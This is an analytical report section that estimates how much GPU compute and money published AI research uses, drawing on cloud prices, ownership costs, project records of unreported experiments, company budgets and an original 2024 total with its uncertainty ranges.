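Large and small projects buy compute in different ways, so no single row is right for all 10,000 papers. The 9,000 papers in the lowest band use an average of about 180 H100 GPU-hours each, which costs about $1,240 at AWS's on-demand price and is too little to justify a one-year contract. The ten largest papers use an average of about 180,000 GPU-hours each, which is enough to negotiate a discount.

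Suppose we price compute at AWS's on-demand rate for papers below 10^22 FLOP and at the transaction price of $2.74 for the 100 papers above it. The two groups use about the same amount of compute, but it costs $22 million for the smaller papers and $9 million for the larger ones. The total is about $32 million, compared with $46 million at the on-demand price throughout and $18 million at the transaction price throughout. In a real estimate, it would make sense to price the two groups separately.

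### Inflation and payments over time

Economists use "discounting" to mean converting a future payment to its present value, as well as to mean reducing a price. The present value is the amount the payer would have to set aside now to cover the payment. A payment due in three years is less of a burden than the same payment today because the payer can invest the money in the meantime.

Google's three-year commitment for eight H100s costs $28,371 a month, or about $1.02 million over 36 months. At 5% annual interest, the present value of those payments is about $950,000, or 7% less, though a customer who pays for everything in advance doesn't get this reduction. The reduction is small compared with the 56% price discount, and the estimator should apply it after that discount because the two measure different things.

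Adjusting past spending for general inflation shows what it was worth in today's money. If prices have risen by 3% a year since 2023, $100,000 spent on GPU rental that year is about $109,000 in 2026 dollars. The adjusted figure doesn't show what the same compute would cost to rent today, because GPU prices don't follow general inflation. Nebius' price for an H200 rose by 54% over the year to October 2026, while AWS cut some of its on-demand prices by almost half in a single month of 2025.

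An estimate of what researchers spent over several years should therefore use each year's prices, adjusted for inflation. An estimate of what it would cost to repeat the work should instead use today's GPU prices for every year, with no inflation adjustment.

### Does a cloud price measure cost?

Many of the organisations that use the most compute own their chips, whereas a cloud price also covers the provider's profit, sales staff and spare capacity. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) measured the difference by estimating the cost of large training runs with both rental prices and the cost of owned hardware.

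They collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, 90 for cloud rental and 52 for purchase, covering 24 types of chip. For the cloud method, they multiplied each model's chip-hours by a rental price for the same chip at about the time the model came out. They also tried to match the cloud to the developer, such as Google Cloud for Google's models and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI's.

The ownership method starts with the price of the chips, servers and networking equipment. The hardware is still useful after a training run, so the run should bear only the value that the hardware loses in the meantime. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware keeps 72% of its value each year, in line with the rate at which newer chips provide more speed per dollar. The cost is then approximately

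**start value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32**

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the annual rate of loss at the start of the run. They then added the cost of electricity.

The cloud method gave costs about twice as high on average as the owned-hardware method, but costs grew at nearly the same rate under both, by 2.5 and 2.4 times a year respectively. Cottier and colleagues concluded that cloud prices are good enough for measuring growth but less reliable for the cost of a particular model, especially if the developer owns its hardware or has a special deal with a cloud company.

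The purchase price of the hardware would be an even worse measure of the cost of one run. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, while the share of its value used up by the training run, plus electricity, came to an estimated $40 million. Anyone who wants to train such a model on their own hardware has to pay the full purchase price, but most of that money pays for work the hardware does before or after the run.

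### Renting and buying in 2026

The same method gives a rough idea of what it costs to own an H100 today. One card costs $25,000–35,000, without the server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). In the breakdown by Cottier and colleagues, the AI chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and electricity, the rest of the server 29% and the network between servers 17%. If those proportions still hold, a $30,000 card needs about $31,000 of other equipment. The formula then gives

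$61,000 × 0.32 / 8,760 ≈ $2.25 an hour.

Adding electricity would bring this to about $2.50, which is close to the $2.74 in the transaction index and a little over a third of AWS's on-demand price. So the factor of two between cloud and ownership costs seems to depend on which cloud price one uses. For someone who can get the prices large customers pay, renting costs only slightly more than owning.

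This calculation assumes the owner's chips are busy all the time. If they are idle half the time, the hardware costs $4.50 per hour of use, the same as renting from Nebius on demand. The owner also has to pay for space, cooling equipment and people to look after the machines.

The $61,000 that the hardware costs would pay for renting an H100 continuously for about 12 months from AWS on demand, 19 months from Nebius on demand or 30 months at the transaction price. A lab that expects to keep its GPUs busy for several years would probably save money by buying them, particularly if its university provides the space and electricity. A lab that needs 64 GPUs for one month would do better to rent.

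The weakest part of the ownership estimate is the assumption about how quickly chips lose value. The H100 came out in 2022, and its rental price rose during 2026 because companies that couldn't get newer chips rented it. Under the 72% rule, it should have lost most of its value by late 2026. Owners who bought before the shortage have done better than the formula predicts, but buyers who pay today's prices could do much worse if supply catches up. The investor Michael Burry has argued that large technology companies exaggerate their profits by overestimating how long their AI chips will keep their value.

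### Which price to use

Replacement cost is the cost of renting the same compute now, so the estimator needs current prices and should convert old work to a current chip. Suppose a 2019 paper used 1,000 V100 GPU-hours. At Google's on-demand price, these would cost $2,480 today, plus the charge for the rest of the machine. An H100 with the same utilisation could do the same calculations in about 126 hours, for $870 at AWS. The lower figure is the better estimate of replacement cost, unless the experiment depends on the original hardware.

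An estimate of what researchers paid should use prices from the time of the work, after all discounts and credits. A group that used only free credits paid nothing, and one that ran its experiments on a cluster bought years earlier may have paid only for electricity. Papers almost never report these details, so a reliable total would have to come from invoices or a survey.

A funder deciding whether the research was a good use of scarce chips needs to know what the chips could otherwise have earned or produced. The best measure is usually a market price based on actual transactions. If a university could have rented out its A100s for $1.49 an hour each, the average price on Akash in November 2026, then each hour of research on one chip cost the university about that much, even though no money changed hands. If the chips would otherwise have been idle and the university couldn't have rented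 them out, the research cost little more than the electricity.

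## How much research compute never appears in papers?

Papers leave out the compute used on failed runs, tuning and abandoned ideas. Correcting for this requires the total-to-reported ratio, which is the compute used by the whole project divided by the compute a reader could work out from the paper. Few projects have published enough to calculate it. The ratio is about 1.3 to 6 for open projects and about 4 to 10 for the research budgets of three companies.

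### What authors leave out

For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs stated in the paper with the number the first author gave in their survey. The author reported more GPUs than the paper did in 65 cases (46.4%), fewer in 21 (15%), and the same number in 54 (38.6%).

Authors' comments suggest two reasons for the extra GPUs. Some had run experiments that they left out of the final paper. Others had used several clusters and reported only the one used for the most experiments. Hao and colleagues do not explain why 21 authors gave a lower number than their papers did, but they may have misremembered. If all 21 did, and such errors raised as many answers as they lowered, they would also account for 21 of the 65 higher answers. That would leave 44 papers, or 31%, that used more GPUs than they reported.

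These figures can't be turned into a ratio because they don't show how many more GPUs the authors used or for how long. Even when the number of GPUs matches, a paper may not report all its compute. A student might spend two months on failed attempts and one week on the final experiments, all on the same four GPUs. The paper would state the right number of GPUs, but if it covered only the final week, it would leave out about 90% of the compute.

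Repeated runs are easier to correct for, if the paper mentions them. Researchers often train the same model several times with different random starting points, called seeds, to check that a result wasn't luck. In *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026), one run took 18 hours on two H100s, or 36 GPU-hours, and five runs took 180. That total excludes tuning, failed jobs and tests of rival methods. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes 2,160 short training runs, covering 48 configurations, nine tasks and five seeds. Together they took about 260 to 415 GPU-hours, and using one seed would have taken a fifth of that. The researchers could not give a total for the whole project because they had no complete records.

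### Open models with fuller records

The most detailed records come from groups that train open language models. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* breaks down the compute for pre-training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model released in 2025. The main run used 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours. More than 100 ablations, experiments that change one thing at a time to see its effect, took another 115,200 GPU-hours. Debugging, including a restart of the main run after an unexpected problem, took 46,080 more. The total was 437,760 GPU-hours, 1.6 times the main run.

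Each ablation was small. Some trained the full-sized model on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion, which takes about 0.9% of the main run's compute. But a hundred of those would use nearly as much compute as the main run. Most of the team's ablations used a smaller model, and one of these took about 290 GPU-hours.

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, kept similar records for the models that preceded Olmo 3. They counted 813 development runs, which used 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours. The whole project used 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs alone. It used 1.5 times as much electricity, with 459 megawatt-hours for development and 913 for the final runs. Six of the models counted as final were unreleased and trained for internal experiments. Counting them as development would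 raise the electricity ratio to about 1.7.

The later paper on Olmo 3 misquotes this result, saying that development took about 50% of total compute. The 2025 paper found that development had about 50% of the impact of the final training, which is a third of the total impact. Measured in GPU-hours, development's share doubled between the two projects, from 41% to 82%.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The table shows the ratio for each stage of Olmo 3. Mid-training is a short stage that follows pre-training and uses carefully chosen data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

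| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data selection | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14 |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 1,900 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning: training | 503,000 | 36,000 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 11 |
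| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 5.6 |

Pre-training has by far the lowest ratio because the final run is so large that the team could do few other experiments at that scale. In the stages that need less compute, they could try dozens of versions.

The number of stages does not fully explain the difference. The SmolLM3 figures cover pre-training and the ablations for mid-training. For the same two stages, Olmo 3 has a ratio of 4.9, three times that of SmolLM3. The SmolLM3 team had a working recipe from a smaller predecessor and planned to finish in about three months, which probably limited its experiments. The two groups may also have kept records differently.

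Even a model's final training run can take more compute than the headline figure. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model from the Swiss AI initiative, puts the main run of its largest version at about 6 million GPU-hours, but calls this an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and time spent loading the model. Allowing for such overheads, the team estimated that the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, almost 50% more, and it doesn't include any experiments.

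*Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists about 2 million GPU-hours of logged production runs, while the supercomputing centre allocated 9 million over the whole project. The allocation is 4.5 times the logged total, but this ratio overstates the compute used for experiments. Some of the other 7 million GPU-hours went to later training stages and evaluation, which the production logs don't cover, and some of the chips may have sat idle.

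| Project | What the ratio compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Noor, an Arabic model family (2022) | Electricity for research and main training | 1.3 |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | GPU-hours for pre-training and its ablations | 1.6 |
| Olmo 3's predecessors (2024–2025) | GPU-hours | 1.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Allocated GPU-hours and logged production runs | 4.5 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | GPU-hours, without synthetic data | 5.6 |

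*A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026) puts the energy use of Noor's early experiments at 10.7 megawatt-hours and that of its main training at 41.6. Noor was developed when developers put less work into the stages after pre-training, so its ratio of early experiments to main training is a poor guide to current models.

Synthetic training data can raise the ratio further. The Allen Institute generated its data for Olmo 3 on AMD chips, whose hours aren't comparable with H100 hours, but emissions can be compared. The project's total emissions were 5.3 times those of the final runs if the synthetic data is excluded, and 6.3 times if it is included. In a smaller project, synthetic data can take most of the compute. Generating the synthetic text for the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) took 48,000 GPU-hours and about 14,400 kilowatt-hours, nine times the electricity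 used in an experiment that trained four models to compare datasets. If other groups reuse such a dataset, an estimate should count its compute only once, as with a base model that others fine-tune.

### Smaller projects

Ordinary research papers rarely report both the compute needed to reproduce their results and the total the project used. An exception is *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which tests language models on a fill-in-the-gaps exercise. Repeating the work without development, failures or restarts would take about 130 GPU-hours. Including them roughly tripled the project's GPU time and almost quadrupled its token count. These figures are partly estimates because one of the two cloud services did not record usage for each project.

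Other papers acknowledge the missing compute without measuring it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) lists 2,996 GPU-hours, assuming every experiment worked the first time, and says the researchers most likely used far more. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a project on eight A800s, gives an unusually detailed account, with about 577 GPU-hours for the original experiments and another 624 for a later set of 36 training runs. The total is still incomplete because the team lacked complete timings for some failed attempts and small tests.

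Many papers report a set of experiments rather than one final run. The 26 models in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how design choices affect a model's ability to handle long texts, took about 170,000 H100-hours. The researchers used more compute for early experiments, evaluation and extra ablations, but they don't say how much. If they used another 170,000 hours, the ratio of total to reported compute would be 2 if an estimator counted all 26 models as reported compute, and 52 if they counted only one. An estimator therefore needs a ratio that matches how they counted the reported compute. A ratio based on final runs, such as the 5.6 for Olmo 3, would be too high if they had already counted every experiment the paper reports.

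None of these accounts covers projects that never became papers. The estimate for the recommender-systems conference included rejected submissions, but researchers also drop many ideas before they submit anything. If a laboratory abandoned one project in three, after each had used half as much compute as a finished one, the abandoned projects would add 25% to the compute of the published ones, on top of any compute the papers left out. Nobody seems to have measured the real share of compute that goes to abandoned projects.

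### Company laboratories

Most of a company's research never leads to a published paper or a released model. In the best-known estimate of how much compute this takes, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $500 million on the final runs of released models.

Epoch AI took the spending figures from reports in The Information and The New York Times. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost "amortized", or spread in its accounts, over several years. OpenAI would therefore have spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added training and research together because it is not known how OpenAI separates them.

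The assumption about amortisation changes the final runs' share only modestly. If the $1 billion was the whole amount, research and development cost $4 billion and the final runs were about 12% of that. If it was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spreads over three years, the total was $6 billion and the final runs were about 8%.

The cost of the final runs is less certain. Epoch AI estimated it for models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, since companies usually train a model some months before they release it. For most of them, it converted an estimated number of FLOP into dollars. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it had better evidence on the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give

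63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million,

or about four-fifths of the estimate for all the models. If GPT-4.5 was at the top of all three ranges, it cost about $1.2 billion and final runs made up about a quarter of the research budget. That is unlikely, but the 10% figure depends heavily on one model.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since provided better data. Both had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for models released about a quarter later.

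| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't. The result for MiniMax depends on its video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's.

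Some of these figures conflict. A breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for only the first nine months of 2025. If that is right, the company spent more than $141 million over the full four quarters, and its final runs were a smaller share of the total. Denain and Wu give two ranges for chip utilisation in reinforcement learning runs, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make those runs more expensive.

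All three ratios are in dollars and would probably be lower in FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. For every dollar that OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent about $9.40 on other research and development. If the other work had half the utilisation, the ratio in FLOP would be

1 + 9.4 / 2 = 5.7.

Morrison and colleagues note that the development share for Olmo 3, 82%, lies within the three companies' range of 77–90%, and suggest that such shares are typical of modern language models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Olmo 3 figure covers one family of models, while the companies' budgets also pay for basic research and for models that are never released. SmolLM3, another modern language model, had a share of 37%, although that figure excludes the later training stages.

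AI companies also split their chips between research and serving users. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60% went to research and development. At Z.ai, which had far fewer customers, the share was 95% in the first half of 2025. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, half of its total compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

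### The world's stock of AI chips

Another way to look for unreported research is to count the world's AI chips and work out who uses them. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were operating if chips take three months to install after sale, and 12 million if they take six. OpenAI used 10–15% of the operating capacity across research, training and services.

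In September 2026, Epoch AI published compute estimates for the five developers it considers the largest users. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed on 8-bit numbers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
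| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the operating stock if the stock was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million.

The estimates rest on very different evidence. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo about its rival. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI guessed that the laboratory and its models use about 46% of Google's chips, with a range from 32% to 67%. All the estimates cover the chips available to each developer, including idle ones.

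OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development. That capacity could supply the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for Olmo 3 in about nine hours. Company research can therefore use far more compute than even an exceptionally large open project, but this comparison doesn't show how much of that research is published.

Google and Microsoft had more papers than any university in the collection studied by Hao and colleagues, and about 22% of all the papers had a senior author from industry. But companies don't disclose how much of their research compute went into those papers. A paper on a small experiment may come from a laboratory that spends billions on experiments it keeps secret. Academic use is just as hard to separate from other cloud use, because a university that rents GPUs from Amazon is one of many customers.

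Chip counts can therefore set an upper bound on the compute of the literature, though a very loose one. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025. If it grew steadily to 16 million H100-equivalents, the average over the year was about 9.7 million, which could provide

9.7 million × 8,760 hours ≈ 85 billion H100-hours.

Published research must have used less than the total of 85 billion hours. The chip data would look much the same whether it used 1% of that total (850 million hours) or 0.1% (85 million), and they provide no useful lower bound.

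### Does one multiplier fit every paper?

A university project with four GPUs can use only as much compute as those GPUs can supply. Multiplying every paper's reported compute by the same number, such as the ratio of about ten for OpenAI, could therefore overestimate how much such a project used.

If the group has only its four GPUs and works for 123 days, like the median project in the survey, it has at most about 11,800 GPU-hours. Suppose the experiments in its paper took 300 GPU-hours, or about three days on all four chips. A ratio of ten would then mean keeping the chips busy for a month, which is quite possible. But if the reported experiments took 3,000 GPU-hours, a ratio of ten would require 30,000, and the group could not have used more than four times what it reported. A small group often has to stop experimenting when its deadline arrives, while a company can move thousands more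 chips to a project that needs them.

A small project might have a high ratio if it involves fine-tuning, as many academic papers do, because a single run takes little compute and researchers can easily try many versions. The later training stages of Olmo 3 had ratios of 11 to 40, but that was a well-funded team trying to build the best model it could, and a student testing one idea may need far fewer attempts. The only small project with a measured ratio here is *Artificiality's First Exam*, at about three, and it mostly ran existing models.

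Even if an estimator knew every paper's ratio of total to reported compute, applying a simple average of those ratios could give a badly wrong total. For the stages of Olmo 3, the six ratios average 19.5. Multiplying the 1.49 million GPU-hours of final runs by 19.5 gives 29 million, three and a half times the true total. The average is too high because the stages with high ratios had small final runs and should have little weight. The right multiplier is 5.6, which is the total compute divided by the total reported compute.

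Among papers, the error could be an overestimate or an underestimate, depending on whether small or large projects have the higher ratios. The largest projects use most of the compute, so an estimator should find their individual ratios where possible.

Until someone does that, it makes sense to use different multipliers for different kinds of paper. If the count already includes all of a paper's reported experiments, a multiplier of 1.5 to 4 seems reasonable, though the evidence is very thin. If only the final run of an open language model is known, the records support about 1.5 to 6, with recent projects that have many training stages near the top of that range. The company ratios of 4 to 10 can be used to estimate a laboratory's whole research budget from its released models, but applying them to a company's individual papers would attribute compute from secret projects to published research.

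These ranges may soon be out of date. Morrison and colleagues expect the ratio to rise as developers add more training stages, and they warn that AI systems that automatically search for better training recipes could increase it further. Such systems can start experiments at any hour, and a paper may describe only the best one.

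## What total do the published figures imply?

Nobody seems to have published a total for the whole AI literature yet, but the available figures suggest that papers from 2024 used roughly 750 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.9 billion at late-2026 cloud prices. The GPU-hour estimate is uncertain by a factor of about seven, and the cost estimate by a factor of about nine. Researchers have published totals for two small parts of the literature, one for a dataset and one for a conference.

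### One dataset

ImageNet-1K is a collection of 1.28 million labelled images that researchers use to train and compare image-recognition models. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, estimated how much electricity this training took from 2017 to 2025. They worked out what share of the ICLR papers that mention ImageNet had trained a model on it from scratch. They then applied this share to a keyword count of the wider literature, which gave 46,179 training runs. For a typical run, they assumed 300 passes through the data on one A100 and measured 0.394 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per pass:

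46,179 × 300 × 0.394 kWh ≈ 5.46 million kWh.

The stated uncertainty of 2.5% covers only mistakes by the language model that sorted the papers. It doesn't account for the possibility that ICLR papers are unusual or that many runs were shorter than 300 passes. The method also effectively counts one run per paper, though many papers involve training dozens of models. Wilson and colleagues call their result a lower bound and note that people had downloaded copies of the dataset from Hugging Face more than 2.5 million times.

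### One conference

The published figure closest to a complete total is for RecSys 2023, the conference on recommender systems. For *From Clicks to Carbon*, Vente, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024) read the 47 accepted full papers to find out what a typical one does. They then ran the most common models on the most common datasets while a smart plug recorded the computer's electricity use every half second. *Green Recommender Systems*, the extended version from 2025, revised the results. The table shows the steps from one run to the whole conference in both versions.

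| Step | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| One model on one dataset | 0.51 kWh | 0.45 kWh |
| One set of experiments (7 models × 3 datasets × 16 settings) | 171 kWh | 151 kWh |
| One paper (40 times as much) | 6,854 kWh | 6,048 kWh |
| All 269 submissions | 1.84 million kWh | 1.63 million kWh |
| Emissions at 481 g of CO2-equivalent per kWh | 886.9 tonnes | 782.5 tonnes |

The average per run probably fell because the extended version added models from another software library. Its introduction still gives the old figure of 3,297 kilograms of emissions per paper, although its own calculation now gives 2,909 kilograms.

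The measurements themselves were reliable, with repeated runs differing by 3.5% on average. The scaling assumptions matter far more:

- **Overhead.** The factor of 40 covers prototypes, debugging and repeated experiments. It is the median answer from a group of software authors and practitioners, whose answers ranged from 5 to 300. Using those extremes, the 2025 total would be 0.2 million or 12.2 million kWh.
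- **Submissions.** Counting only the 47 accepted papers would cut the total to 0.28 million kWh.
- **Settings.** Thirteen of the 47 papers don't report searching for good settings. If they tried only one setting per model, the total would be about 26% lower.
- **Missing models.** The experiments left out transformers, which 21 of the 47 papers used and which usually need more compute. This makes the total too low by an unknown amount.

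The emission factor also varies about twelvefold between places, but it affects only the tonnes of CO2 and not the compute.

The overhead is therefore the weakest assumption, and using a median weakens it further, because calculating a total requires the mean. If three people had answered 5, 40 and 300, the median would be 40 but the mean would be 115, and using the mean would nearly triple the total.

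Converting the electricity to GPU-hours gives a rough test of the overhead of 40. One of the workstations, with a single consumer GPU, used 0.33 kWh in 0.57 hours, an average of about 0.58 kW. At that rate, one set of experiments takes about 260 GPU-hours, and a whole paper, with an overhead of 40, takes about 10,400. A group with four GPUs would have to run all of them continuously for 109 days. That is just possible in a project of 123 days, the median in the survey by Hao and colleagues, but 109 days seems high for an average. An overhead of 300 would keep the same four GPUs busy for more than two years.

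Some researchers estimate much lower overheads for their own work. *ALPEC* (2024), a study of software that detects brief awakenings during sleep, lists 391 GPU-hours of experiments. The researchers guess that exploratory and repeated runs brought the project's emissions to three times the reported amount. With an overhead of 3 instead of 40, the RecSys total would be about 120,000 kWh.

### How many papers used GPUs?

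A total for the whole literature starts with a count of papers, and the published counts measure different things.

| What the count covers | Year | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications in computer science | 2024 | 258,000 |
| Papers in all sciences that used a foundation model as it was | 2023 | 60,500 |
| Papers in all sciences that customised a foundation model | 2023 | 20,700 |
| Openly available AI papers that name an AI chip | 2024 | nearly 49,000 |

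The largest count comes from Stanford HAI, which used software to identify AI papers in a database of English-language publications. It found 258,000 for 2024, up 6.3% from the year before and up from about 102,000 in 2013. About 62,500 of the papers were in online repositories, where authors often post work before a journal or conference accepts it. The count is too high for estimating total compute because many of the papers are theoretical or used no GPU.

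The two middle rows come from *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* used language models to read the sentences around citations and decide whether a paper had used the cited model or only mentioned it. Counting every citation as use would have overestimated adoption by 160%. The count includes biology, physics and other sciences, but leaves out AI papers that train a new model from scratch.

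The last count, from Air Street Press, is the best starting point because a paper that names a chip almost certainly used one. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, only about 52% of the papers with a known type of GPU named it. If that share holds generally, then

49,000 / 0.52 ≈ 94,000

papers used AI chips in 2024. A round figure of 100,000 is reasonable, with a range from 50,000 to 200,000. The lower end would mean that nearly every paper that used a GPU named it, and the upper end would be more than three-quarters of Stanford HAI's count.

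### How many GPU-hours did each paper use?

Neither the paper nor the project's website, *Chasing Compute*, gives the average GPU-hours per paper, so estimators have to assume a figure. The survey covered how many GPUs authors used and how many hours each GPU ran on average, so multiplying the two answers would give GPU-hours for most of the 312 papers.

Papers that report their GPU-hours give some idea of what small projects use. ALPEC lists 391, the five runs in the study of oracle bone characters took 180, and a typical set of RecSys experiments takes about 260. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), which tested 1,345 combinations of settings on small models, reports about 2,020 H100 GPU-hours. These papers are not a random sample, since authors who report their hours may differ from those who don't.

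Suppose the less compute-intensive four-fifths of papers average 400 GPU-hours. If those papers account for 10–16% of the compute, matching their share of hardware capability in Chen and colleagues' data, the mean for all papers is between

0.8 × 400 / 0.16 = 2,000 and 0.8 × 400 / 0.10 = 3,200 GPU-hours.

Large projects probably also run longer, which would raise the mean, so 3,000 is a reasonable central value. The true mean could easily be five times higher or lower. Many papers outside the leading conferences use less hardware, and Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the foundation models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 1 billion parameters. At the other extreme, the long-text study *Cracks in the Foundation* used 170,000 H100-hours, as many as 425 papers using 400 GPU-hours each.

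### An original estimate for 2024

The total below is this report's own calculation. It includes the GPUs that authors used themselves, but not the compute used by commercial models they accessed through an API. Each range is a judgement meant to have about a 90% chance of including the true value.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that used GPUs | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 |
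| Mean reported GPU-hours per paper | 600 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 5 |
| Ratio of total to reported compute | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $0.83 | $2.50 | $7.50 | 3 |

The range in the third row is slightly wider than the 1.5 to 4 that the few available project records support. The prices run from about that of the cheapest interruptible H100 to a little above AWS's on-demand rate. The central price suits a mixture of mostly A100s, H100s and consumer cards.

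Multiplying the central values gives

100,000 × 3,000 × 2.5 = 750 million GPU-hours,

which would keep about 86,000 GPUs busy all year. At $2.50 an hour, they would cost about $1.9 billion. If the average chip was as fast as an A100 and achieved 30% utilisation, the total comes to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or half of Epoch AI's estimate for the single training run behind Grok 4.

The low and high cases depend on whether the errors in the four inputs are independent.

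| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, independent errors | 110 million | 750 million | 4.9 billion |
| GPU-hours, all errors in the same direction | 38 million | 750 million | 15 billion |
| Cost, independent errors | $210 million | $1.9 billion | $17 billion |
| Cost, all errors in the same direction | $31 million | $1.9 billion | $110 billion |

### How the uncertainties combine

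If every input were at its high end, the cost would be 2 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 60 times the central value. Independent errors are unlikely to line up like this. To combine them, an estimator takes the logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts the result back:

e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 8.9.

The cost is therefore uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction. GPU-hours are uncertain by a factor of 6.6, because they don't depend on the price.

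Errors can also be correlated. If researchers keep their GPUs much busier than the estimator thinks, the estimates of reported GPU-hours per paper and of unreported work would both be too low. If those two errors always moved together, the uncertainty in the cost would rise from a factor of 8.9 to about 14.

Other errors partly cancel. For example, an estimator who counts fewer of a paper's experiments as reported compute needs a higher ratio. If errors in reported compute and the ratio always moved in opposite directions, the uncertainty would fall to a factor of about 5. Errors in the paper count can also partly cancel, since a broader definition of an AI paper adds many small projects and lowers the mean compute per paper.

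The range also extends much further above the central estimate than below it. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average cost is about $4.5 billion, more than twice the central estimate. The average is the right figure to use for an expected cost, although it depends heavily on the least plausible high values.

### Which input matters most?

Better data on GPU-hours per paper would narrow the range most. If estimators knew the mean within a factor of 2 instead of 5, the uncertainty in the cost would fall from a factor of 8.9 to 5.1. A perfect count of the papers that used GPUs would reduce it only to 7.9.

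The price is the second-largest source of uncertainty, but much of that uncertainty disappears once the estimator decides which price to use. A funder that wants the cost at AWS's on-demand rate can look up the rate. With a fixed price and a mean known within a factor of 2, the total would be uncertain by a factor of only 3.3.

A few dozen very large projects could change the mean considerably. Fifty projects the size of Apertus, at about 6 million GPU-hours each, would use as much as the central estimate implies for all reported compute, 300 million GPU-hours. A random sample of a few hundred papers would probably include no reports from projects that large.

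### Checks against other figures

The RecSys study implies about 10,400 GPU-hours per submission, fairly close to the central estimate of 7,500 per paper. This agreement is partly a coincidence, because the RecSys figure is the compute for a small set of experiments multiplied by 40, while the central estimate is a much larger average multiplied by 2.5. The GPUs also differ, since the RecSys hours are on a consumer card.

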